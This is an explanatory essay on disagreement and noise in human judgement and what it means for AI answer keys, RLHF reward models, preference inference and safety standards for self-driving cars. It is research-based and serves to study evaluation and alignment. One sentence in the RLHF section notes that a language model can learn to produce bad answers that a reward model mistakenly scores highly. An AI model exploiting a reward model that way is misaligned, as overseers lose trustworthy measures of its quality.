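*Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, draws on a study of an insurance company whose staff priced identical policies and valued identical claims. According to a review of the book, strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference was 55% between underwriters, who set the prices, and 43% between claims adjusters, who decide the payouts. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median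 answer was 10%. As a share of the average price, a 10% gap would mean quotes of $950 and $1,050 for the same policy, while a 55% gap means $725 and $1,275.

Judges also differ widely. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analysed the sentences that 208 American federal judges gave to the same 16 imaginary offenders, all convicted of bank robbery or fraud. The average prison term was seven years. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, put the average difference between the sentences two randomly chosen judges would give the same offender at 3.5 years.

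The facts of the case, such as the type of crime and the offender's record, explained 45% of the variation in prison terms. Another 21% arose because some judges were harsher overall than others. Most of the rest came from judges reacting differently to particular features of a case. For example, they differed over how much more serious bank robbery was than fraud. Each case description contained only seven facts, so judges might have disagreed less if they had known more.

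Records of real sentences show smaller differences, but these are differences between judges' average sentences. Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that, for similar caseloads, the averages of two typical judges differed by about 17% in 1986–87. Two judges can have the same average and still disagree about almost every defendant, if one is severe on robbers and lenient on fraudsters and the other does the reverse. An answer key must give a correct answer for each case, so agreement on average is not enough.

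strategy+business reports that the share of breast cancers radiologists miss on screening mammograms ranges from zero to more than 50%. If a developer used one radiologist's readings as the answer key, an AI system would lose marks for every cancer it found that the radiologist had missed.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured how well professionals agree when they grade AI systems. GDPval is OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. For 220 of its tasks, experts in the occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without labels to show which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers recorded a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and defined the agreement between two graders as

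1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|,

where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are their verdicts. Graders who prefer the same piece of work therefore agree fully, and a grader who declares a tie half agrees with one who has a preference. Average agreement was 70.8%, where two people tossing coins would reach 50%.

Graders agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a professional's, so agreement is likely to fall as models improve. This has little effect on a model's overall result, because OpenAI averaged nine comparisons per task over the 220 tasks. It matters more when judging whether a model did one particular task well.

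### Official answers that many people reject

GDPval's graders compare pieces of work, but most AI tests have a key with one correct answer per question. When Ying and colleagues gave people questions from nine such tests, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. In an earlier version of the study, with ten tests and 240 participants, average agreement was 63.5%. On more than a quarter of the 300 questions in that version, fewer than half of the participants agreed with the key.

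Participants rated each possible answer on a scale from 1 to 100, and in the earlier version 58% of their ratings fell between 20 and 80. The answer keys, however, nearly always treated an answer as completely right or completely wrong. When the researchers later asked participants how confident they were, many were confident in their middling ratings. Such a rating can therefore mean that someone is quite sure a remark is only mildly supportive, rather than unsure how to rate it.

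Missing context may explain some of the low agreement. Participants saw the remark about quotations and art, which the key lists as unsupportive, without the surrounding conversation. In context, it might have been a grudging reply to someone who had hoped for praise. Asking more people the same question would not supply that context.

### What a majority vote can correct

Developers often settle disagreements by majority vote. Suppose nine people independently answer a question with two options, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

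Σ C(9, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(9−*k*) ≈ 0.98,

where the sum runs over *k* = 5 to 9 and C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 27%. The table shows what happens with other groups.

| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |
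| 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |

In a majority vote, a larger group is more likely to outvote random errors made by a minority, as in the first two rows. But when most people share a bias towards the same wrong answer, as in the bottom row, a larger group is more likely to choose that answer.

Using the majority's answer as the answer key can go badly wrong. On the Linda problem, 81% of Stanovich and West's students gave the wrong answer by the textbook standard. If a developer had polled nine such students to build the key, the majority would have given the textbook answer less than 2% of the time.

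A high average score can hide questions like this one. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on nine-tenths of a test's questions but only 30% of the time on the other tenth. Their average is 84%. A majority vote among a very large group would still get that last tenth wrong, and no one could tell from the votes which questions those were.

Averaging numerical estimates has the same strength and weakness. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* independent estimates has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. Averaging four estimates therefore halves the noise, and averaging 12 removes about 71% of it. Kahneman overstates the effect in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), where he says that taking 12 underwriters' assessments of one risk would eliminate the noise. He also mentions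 that Google has at least four people assess each job candidate independently.

Independence is hard to achieve in practice. Underwriters may have trained on the same manual, and people who label data online may look up the same web page or ask the same chatbot. If the errors of any two people correlate at *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average is

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With a correlation of 0.25, averaging 12 estimates removes only 44% of the noise, and no number of estimates can remove more than half.

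GDPval's graders may have shared a bias against work they suspected was an AI system's. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files, but Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, and other models had recognisable styles. If graders did mark such work down, hiring more of them would not have corrected the result.

### Keeping every answer

Instead of taking a vote, developers can record the share of people who gave each answer, which researchers call a soft label. If 60 people out of 100 find a remark ironic, the key lists it as 60% ironic. Ying and colleagues recommend this for judgements on which people reasonably vary, and suggest scoring models by how closely their spread of answers matches the human one. One measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

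Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the share of people who give answer *x* and *q*(*x*) is the share of the model's answers that are *x*. A perfect match scores 0.

Choosing a soft label instead of a single label can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model calls the remark ironic 90% of the time and another does so 55% of the time. If the answer key is "ironic", the first model scores 90% and the second 55%. But the first model's divergence from the human spread is 0.31 and the second's is 0.005, so the second is much closer to people.

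Soft labels can also improve training. Ying and colleagues describe CIFAR-10H, a dataset published by Joshua Peterson and colleagues in 2019, which records the full range of labels people gave to a well-known collection of small photographs. Image classifiers trained on these labels did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures than classifiers trained on majority labels, and were harder to fool with deliberately altered images. A likely reason is that when 60% of people call a photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog, the split contains information about how cats and dogs resemble each other, which is lost if the photograph is labelled only "cat".

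A spread of answers is useful only if other people would produce a similar one. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, tested this with data from two experiments, each with 60 Italian speakers. In one, participants saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two made-up words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. No dictionary could give the right answer, and the average level of disagreement was equivalent to a split of about 71 to 29.

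The researchers then repeatedly split the participants into two random halves. The share of people choosing each option in one half closely tracked the share in the other, with adjusted correlations of 0.85 and 0.90 in the two experiments. One participant's choices would make a poor answer key, but the distribution of choices across the group was stable enough to test a model against. All the participants were aged 19 to 35, so older Italians might choose differently.

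A soft label does not show why people are divided. An even split could mean that everyone is unsure or that two confident camps disagree, as with the photograph of The Dress. Ying and colleagues found signs of confident camps on some questions about irony and fantasy worlds, where participants' answers clustered at opposite ends of the scale. A model that gives each answer half the time would match the overall split without resembling any of the participants. The researchers suggest that a model imitating one person should be as consistent as that person, and that the group's spread should come from combining many such imitations.

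### Self-agreement as a yardstick

A test of how well a model imitates a person needs to allow for people changing their answers. In the original 2024 version of their study, Park and colleagues did this by comparing the model's accuracy with each participant's own consistency. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey as that person. The model's answers matched the person's 68.85% of the time, while participants matched their own answers from two weeks earlier 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.85.

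Dividing is meant to keep a model from losing marks for failing to predict answers that the person wouldn't repeat. Without this adjustment, a model would score lower on erratic people than on steady ones, even if it imitated both equally well.

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so 0.85 does not mean 85% of the best possible score. As in the example of the red and black cards, someone who gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, at random, will repeat an earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 80% of the time. The researchers' method would give this model a score of 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18, because its predictions leave out the person's random variation.

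The same holds for questions with more options. If a person gives each answer *i* with probability *pᵢ*, independently on each occasion, their self-agreement is Σ*pᵢ*². That sum can't exceed the largest *pᵢ*, which is the score of a forecaster who always predicts the person's most common answer. The two are equal only if the person always gives the same answer or is equally likely to give each of the answers they ever give.

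How far a model's accuracy could exceed a person's self-agreement depends on how the person's wavering is spread across questions. On a survey of yes-or-no questions, someone with a self-agreement of 68% might give their usual answer 80% of the time on every question, and then the best score a model could expect would be 80%. Or they might be perfectly consistent on 36% of the questions and toss a coin on the rest, and then no model could expect to do better than 68%. Researchers can't tell these cases apart question by question from two sittings, but they could with several more. Memory of the first sitting can also raise self-agreement, and genuine changes of mind can lower it.

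GDPval's figures are open to the same misreading, that an automated grader is almost as good as it could be. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the experts' agreement with one another (70.8%). If there were no ties and every comparison were equally hard, experts with that level of agreement would each give the usual verdict about 82% of the time. An automated grader that always gave the usual verdict would agree with them that often, so the room for improvement could be 16 points instead of five.

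A model can also score near the human level while capturing little about the individual. In the 2026 version of their study, Park and colleagues trained a model on other participants' interviews, surveys and choices. In the economic games, it predicted nearly the same choice for everyone, yet its predictions differed from people's actual choices by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was close to the 0.21 by which people's own choices differed when they played again.

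Park and colleagues therefore also tested whether simulated survey answers were closer to the real person's answers or to those of a generic simulation given no information about the person. Simulations based only on demographic details, such as age and sex, matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the person 61%. Simulations that also used the interview and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73%. This comparison is better evidence that a model has captured something personal than a ratio to self-agreement is.

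The most accurate predictions of individual answers can also misrepresent a group. If 100 people each answer "yes" with a probability of 80%, a poll will find about 80 saying yes and 20 saying no. A model that predicts each person's usual answer will be right about 80% of the time, but it will predict 100 yeses. A model that varies its answers as people do will reproduce the poll result, but match individuals only 68% of the time. That lower accuracy is acceptable for imitating an opinion poll, but an assistant guessing what its user wants should aim for 80%.

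### When one correct answer is a mistake

When a question has a factual answer, disagreement means that someone is wrong. If two radiologists disagree about whether a mammogram shows cancer, a biopsy or a later diagnosis may reveal which of them is mistaken. Such results make a better answer key than any vote among radiologists. When they aren't available, combining several independent readings is a reasonable substitute, provided that radiologists don't tend to miss the same tumours.

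No later event shows whether a prison sentence was right. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* explains that diversity of opinion is often welcome, but courts are meant to speak with "one voice", so that a sentence depends on the crime and not on which judge hears the case. This is a strong reason to want judges to agree, but it doesn't settle which sentence they should agree on.

Clancy and colleagues asked the judges what they mainly hoped to achieve with some of their sentences. In one case, a young accomplice with no criminal record took part in a bank robbery that left at least one victim seriously injured. Deterring other people was the main aim for 39% of the judges, rehabilitation for 25% and deterring the offender from further crime for 18%. The others wanted to keep the offender off the streets or give the punishment the crime deserved. Averaging their sentences would produce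 a compromise between these aims that few of the judges had chosen, and would hide their disagreement about what the sentence should achieve.

A legislature can make that choice and bind judges to it. Anderson and colleagues found that the gap between typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% to 11% in the early years of the federal sentencing guidelines. That alone does not show that the sentences became more just. Developers can also increase agreement by giving data labelers very detailed instructions. High agreement may then show only that the labelers followed the instructions.

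Professionals can also disagree because they understand a term differently. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026), 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven language models decided whether fictional people with conditions such as autism and ADHD needed long-term help from someone else, as Polish disability boards do for real applicants. Under the regulations, this depends on whether people can meet their "basic life needs" without help. Physicians and models took these needs to be mainly survival and self-care, while psychologists gave more weight to communication and social life. Psychologists also granted support more often.

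The models would look fairly accurate if graded against the physicians' answers, but too strict if graded against the psychologists'. A majority vote would not resolve this. If each profession voted as a bloc, the physicians would win by 18 to 17, and two more psychologists in the study would have reversed the result. The experts' decisions about support were also not significantly related to their own ratings of how well the people in the cases functioned, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from inconsistency rather than principle.

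Asking the same people the same questions again helps to separate noise from lasting differences. If two experts disagree with each other on 40% of cases and with their own earlier answers on nearly as many, most of their disagreement is noise. If each expert nearly always gives the same verdict again, they have different standards. A lasting difference can still be a mistake, such as when a radiologist always overlooks the same kind of tumour, so developers also need to ask people for their reasons.

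How developers should handle disagreement depends on why people disagree. Ying and colleagues distinguish questions whose evidence is ambiguous from questions that people read in different ways. If people misread a question, developers should rewrite it before using anyone's answers. If some people lacked a relevant fact, developers should supply it and ask again. If people still disagree because they have different values or tastes, the answer key should keep the different answers. In the Polish case, developers could separately report a model's agreement with physicians and with psychologists, and let the Polish authorities decide which needs count as basic.

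## Can AI be judged by preferences that are inconsistent?

Developers often call an AI assistant "aligned" if it does what people want, and they train it on people's choices between possible answers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the "preferentist" approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. This approach rests on the assumption that people have definite preferences, unlike the client whose ranking of flats changed with the wording of the advertisements.

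### Turning choices into scores

The best-known way to train models on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rawat (2026) describes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. Human annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the language model can learn to produce bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

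To get from choices to scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

This formula also describes a language model's choices at a temperature of 1. Applied to people, it gives an answer that scores 1 point higher than another a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

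The formula allows for noise by letting the lower-scoring answer win sometimes, but it cannot represent majorities that run in a circle. Suppose most choices favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. Matching all three majorities would require *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C) > *r*(A), which is impossible. If each answer beats the next by two to one, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the formula predicts a 50:50 split on every pair. The reward model would then represent the annotators as indifferent, although they clearly favoured one answer in each pair.

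### One person's circle or a crowd's

Circular preferences can come from one person or from a group. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says they arise within one person when different features decide different comparisons. An annotator might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its friendly tone. The experiments with gambles suggest that some people do choose in circles, though probably a minority.

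A group's majority preferences can form a circle even if every member is perfectly consistent, as in the earlier example of three voters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) puts a lower limit on the chance of this by dividing the answers into separate sets of three. If three annotators rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a circle one time in 18. Thirty answers make ten separate sets, so the chance of at least one circle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. Real annotators don't rank at random, and they will mostly agree about terrible answers, so circles should be rarer when the answers differ greatly in quality.

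How a developer should handle circular preferences depends on their source. If the circle appears only when the preferences of consistent people who disagree are combined, each person could have an assistant that suits them. Personalisation won't help someone whose own preferences are circular, because that person has no favourite answer.

Groups with different preferences can produce the same pairwise choices. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The group then splits 50:50 on every pair. It would split the same way if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if everybody chose by tossing a coin. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, developers need people to rank at least three answers to tell such groups apart.

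Pooling also involves a choice about how to count votes, even when there is no circle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting system that gives an answer a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A gets six points and B gets seven, so the reward model will favour B. That may be a sensible compromise, since two of the five annotators like A least. But developers are deciding whose wishes count when they choose the formula. As Rawat puts it, pooled comparisons do not reveal a neutral "human preference".

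Bradley-Terry training can even overrule a unanimous group. Rawat describes a proof that this can happen when the reward model must score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Rawat also simulated a case designed to show the problem, with 2,000 comparisons per pair. The fitted scores reversed a unanimous preference in all 30 runs, while a different voting rule never did.

### How often annotators agree

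Annotators disagree often enough for these choices to matter. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence, three raters picked the better of two replies in emotional conversations. Two raters agreed 57.6% of the time on average, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random.

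Some disagreement is mild. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs of answers, and the two groups gave different verdicts on 30% of the pairs. They favoured opposite answers on only 4.5% of the pairs. In the remaining disagreements, one group called a tie and the other did not.

Annotators also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This fits the evidence that people change their choices most often between options they value almost equally. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences, which makes the test more reliable but leaves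 out the close decisions.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of these answers don't express a preference at all. They searched two datasets for cases in which one annotator had rated the same or very similar material more than once. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm rating of 100, and a reworded version 0. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired harm ratings differed by more than 30 points.

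These inconsistencies were partly systematic, since the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the result. It is weaker evidence that the consistent annotators were right, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent even without reading carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

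### Doing without a single score

Some researchers have replaced the single score with methods that can represent circles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second term to the difference in scores:

*s*(A, B) = *r*(A) − *r*(B) + *c*(A, B).

The total *s*(A, B) replaces the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. The new term *c* depends on the pair and changes sign when A and B swap places. If three answers have equal scores and *c* is 0.69 for A over B, B over C, and C over A, each beats the next two-thirds of the time. A fourth answer with a much higher score *r* can still beat all three.

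On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, this method improved one small model's result by only 1.23% over the better of two simpler methods. The gain may be small because circular preferences are uncommon in such data, or because the test does little to detect them.

Representing circular preferences doesn't settle which answer to give. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game between two models, each trying to produce the answer that people prefer. The solution is a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time. For the three-answer circle, that means giving each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the solution must mix answers whenever no single answer is preferred by a majority to each of the others. Random variation may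 be fair to a divided public asking for jokes, but a patient choosing between three treatments would reasonably expect advice that doesn't depend on chance.

### Wants and mistakes

In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system works out what people want by watching what they do, instead of asking them to compare answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is never enough to do this, even if the system knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

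They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The system sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). Many pairs of *p* and *R* produce the same behaviour:

- The person wants exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and gets every decision wrong.
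- The person wants nothing, and acts out of habit.

Any set of preferences can fit any behaviour, given strange enough assumptions about how a person turns preferences into actions. For example, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit might want to smoke, or might want to stop but repeatedly fail.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both parts of any sensible account of a person produces an account in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Researchers therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what people want from its opposite.

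The three absurd accounts above are also about as simple as any account can be, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, but they prove only the result about reversal.

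People still judge what others want all the time, and often agree. They must share assumptions about what people tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that AI systems need them too.

### The doughnut shop and the café

Modest assumptions about how people err can help in inferring their preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, assumed that people may have false beliefs and give too much weight to immediate rewards. In their model, a reward that is *d* steps away shrinks to 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, because they are worth $3.44 and $3.23 now. When the 30th day arrives,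 the person will change their mind and take the $100.

In one test, a simulated person went out to eat three times, choosing a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the person took a longer route that avoided passing close to a doughnut shop. A model that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. A model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour made sense as a way to avoid giving in. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

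This is an answer to the impossibility result, since under one plausible assumption about error, the most frequent choice was inferred to be the less preferred one. But 59% is far from certain, and 54% of 50 people is barely a majority. The model also assumes that the preference that ignores delay is the true one. Most people trying to eat well would agree, but the three trips can't show that they are right.

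*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a person's biases can help an observer infer their preferences. A perfectly rational diner who prefers a café to doughnuts goes to the café whether the preference is slight or strong, so the choice doesn't show how strong it is. If the observer knows that the diner is easily tempted, seeing them walk past the doughnuts shows that they like the café a lot. However, treating a systematically biased person as if their errors were random can produce worse results than not learning from their behaviour at all.

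Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the more general assumption that people make good use of limited thought, an idea from Lieder and Griffiths. This rules out the person who gets everything exactly wrong, and it gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that researchers can make this work in practice. They also object that mental shortcuts favoured by evolution may not suit the goals of the people who inherited them.

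### What people would want on reflection

An AI system could instead aim for considered preferences, what people would want if they were better informed and had thought longer. Cornell students revised most of their circular choices, which makes this look promising. An assistant could tell a client that their choices conflict and ask which one they stand by.

The main objection is that reflection may not lead to a single answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that some people changed their minds about the Allais paradox after hearing an argument for one side. An assistant that decides which arguments a client hears could therefore shape the preference it is meant to discover.

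People's values also change in ways that don't correct a mistake. Someone who takes up the violin may come to care about music more than money, without having been misinformed before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that neither set of preferences is then more rational than the other. RLHF doesn't avoid this problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that RLHF trains a model on preferences as they were when developers collected the data.

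### Judging an assistant by its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an AI system by norms that suit its role, much as people judge a doctor or a teacher. They argue that RLHF already does something like this. Annotators usually judge how well an answer follows instructions, or whether it is harmful, rather than report what they want for themselves. Their choices are therefore evidence about those standards.

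In this account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, respects the user's values and lets them develop, and refuses to help the user harm others. It also recognises that some choices have no best answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy at risk of severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The assistant should help this person understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It can do this well even if the person's preference changes from day to day, so this standard depends much less on coherent preferences.

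Deciding who sets the norms is difficult. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that norms are contested and that some are oppressive. They want the people an AI system affects to negotiate its standards, and they would sometimes give more weight to those it could harm most, since a majority of annotators may overlook an insult aimed at a minority. But people would still have to judge whether particular answers meet the agreed standard, and could do so inconsistently. The annotator who rated the reactor request both 100 and 0 was already applying a norm against harm. A written rule against helping to disable safety systems would make that contradiction easier to spot and correct, if the negotiators had thought of the case.

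## Should AI be held to what people do or to a higher standard?

Whoever writes the standards for an AI system has to decide how high to set them. They could ask the system to match what people in the same job do now, mistakes included, or what those people ought to do. They could also choose a standard that doesn't refer to people.

### Doing better than the present process

When an AI system would take over somebody's work, it is natural to compare it with that person's record, which shows what will happen if nobody adopts the system. A stricter standard can do harm by keeping a worse human process in place. Suppose doctors at a hospital make 100 serious errors a year, an available AI system would make 60, and a regulator insists on waiting three years for a system that would make 10. During the wait, patients would suffer 120 more serious errors than if the hospital had adopted the available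 system.

This calculation assumes the better system will arrive at the same time either way. If developers relax once the 60-error system is on sale, the better one may come later, and each year of delay means 50 more errors. A delay of more than 2.4 years would outweigh the benefit of the lenient standard. The case for using people's actual record is therefore strongest when regulators can raise the standard as the technology improves.

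Regulators also need to compare the system with the person it replaces. A driverless taxi may replace a professional driver on one trip and a customer who would have driven home drunk on the next, and the average driver is unlike either of them.

### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics of AI hold it to a standard that people don't meet. They are concerned with explanations rather than error rates. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, said that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the technology.

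Zerilli and colleagues reply that human explanations leave out most of what goes on in the brain. A loan officer may give sensible reasons for refusing an applicant without realising that they decided within seconds because the applicant looked scruffy. Judges decide which witnesses to believe, and appeal courts are reluctant to overrule them. Zerilli and colleagues would ask people and algorithms for the same kind of explanation, one that names the factors that mattered. For example, an insurer could tell a customer that driving less at night would have lowered their premium. Scrutiny should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides.

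According to Young (2022), psychologists Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes the argument that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people and that it is therefore a mistake to want them to be more transparent. But matching people's transparency may not be enough. If two accountants keep equally illegible books, their clients should demand better from both. Likewise, matching the error rate of a careless workforce is a low standard for an AI system.

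### Copies, scale and responsibility

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard on the grounds that people design algorithms and can change them. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the angle of the Boeing 737 Max, and software that relied heavily on that sensor pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers would need to know about the reliance on one sensor, not just that the software "believed" the plane was climbing. They could then redesign the software, which is far easier than changing a pilot's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people bear more responsibility for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide, and should normally hold algorithms to a higher standard.

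Copies of a model also share its errors. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo's driverless taxis passed school buses, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the buses were loading or unloading students, and that Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. A software fault like this can endanger children wherever the company operates, not just on one human driver's route.

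Shared errors can make disasters more likely even if average harm stays the same. If each of 10,000 drivers independently has a 1% chance of a dangerous habit, about 100 of them will have it. If 10,000 cars run the same software, and that software has a 1% chance of the same habit, the expected number is again 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. A regulator who wants to avoid the worst outcome has good reason to test the software more strictly than any one driver. On the other hand, a single update can correct every car, which is impossible with people.

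Zerilli and colleagues answer the objection about scale by noting that some people's decisions also affect millions, such as those of supreme court judges. This shows that some people deserve as much scrutiny as a widely used model, but ordinary drivers don't. The closest human equivalent to the software that drives a fleet of cars may be the syllabus that a whole country uses to learn to drive.

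Responsibility is a separate problem. People who make serious mistakes risk dismissal, fines or prison, but algorithms don't. Zerilli and colleagues reply that punishment exists to counteract bad human motives, which algorithms don't have. However, punishment also gives well-meaning people a reason to check their work and gives victims someone to hold to account. If AI takes over the work, a company or its staff must be held to account instead.

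Even Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They ask what reason there would otherwise be to use it. In driving, AI may already be that much better than the average person, but regulators have chosen a different human benchmark.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is already the legal standard for people's driving, according to the government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

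The government published the draft principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026), which considers a careful and competent driver better than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier proposed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

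Nobody has precisely defined a careful and competent driver or measured how often one crashes. When the government asked for evidence, most respondents listed good habits, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The British draft says that any human data used for comparison should come from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the rules. These conditions describe how people drive at certain times rather than a fixed group of people, since the same commuter could meet them one day and check a phone at the wheel the next. The resulting standard would come from real driving but leave out many of the lapses that make people inconsistent.

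UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules would apply the same ideal internationally, requiring automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. The rules are not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives participating countries six months to object, and more than a fifth would have to object to block the rules.

Manufacturers will have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a competent and careful driver. Under the guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this driver is a "general concept", and manufacturers should explain how they apply it but may choose among several approaches. Two companies could therefore satisfy the same rule by comparing their cars with different imaginary drivers.

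Precise models of the ideal driver can also be unrealistic. An earlier UN regulation, for automated lane-keeping, includes two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. Researchers applied them to 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in. The models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one generally braked later.

### A driver who always pays attention

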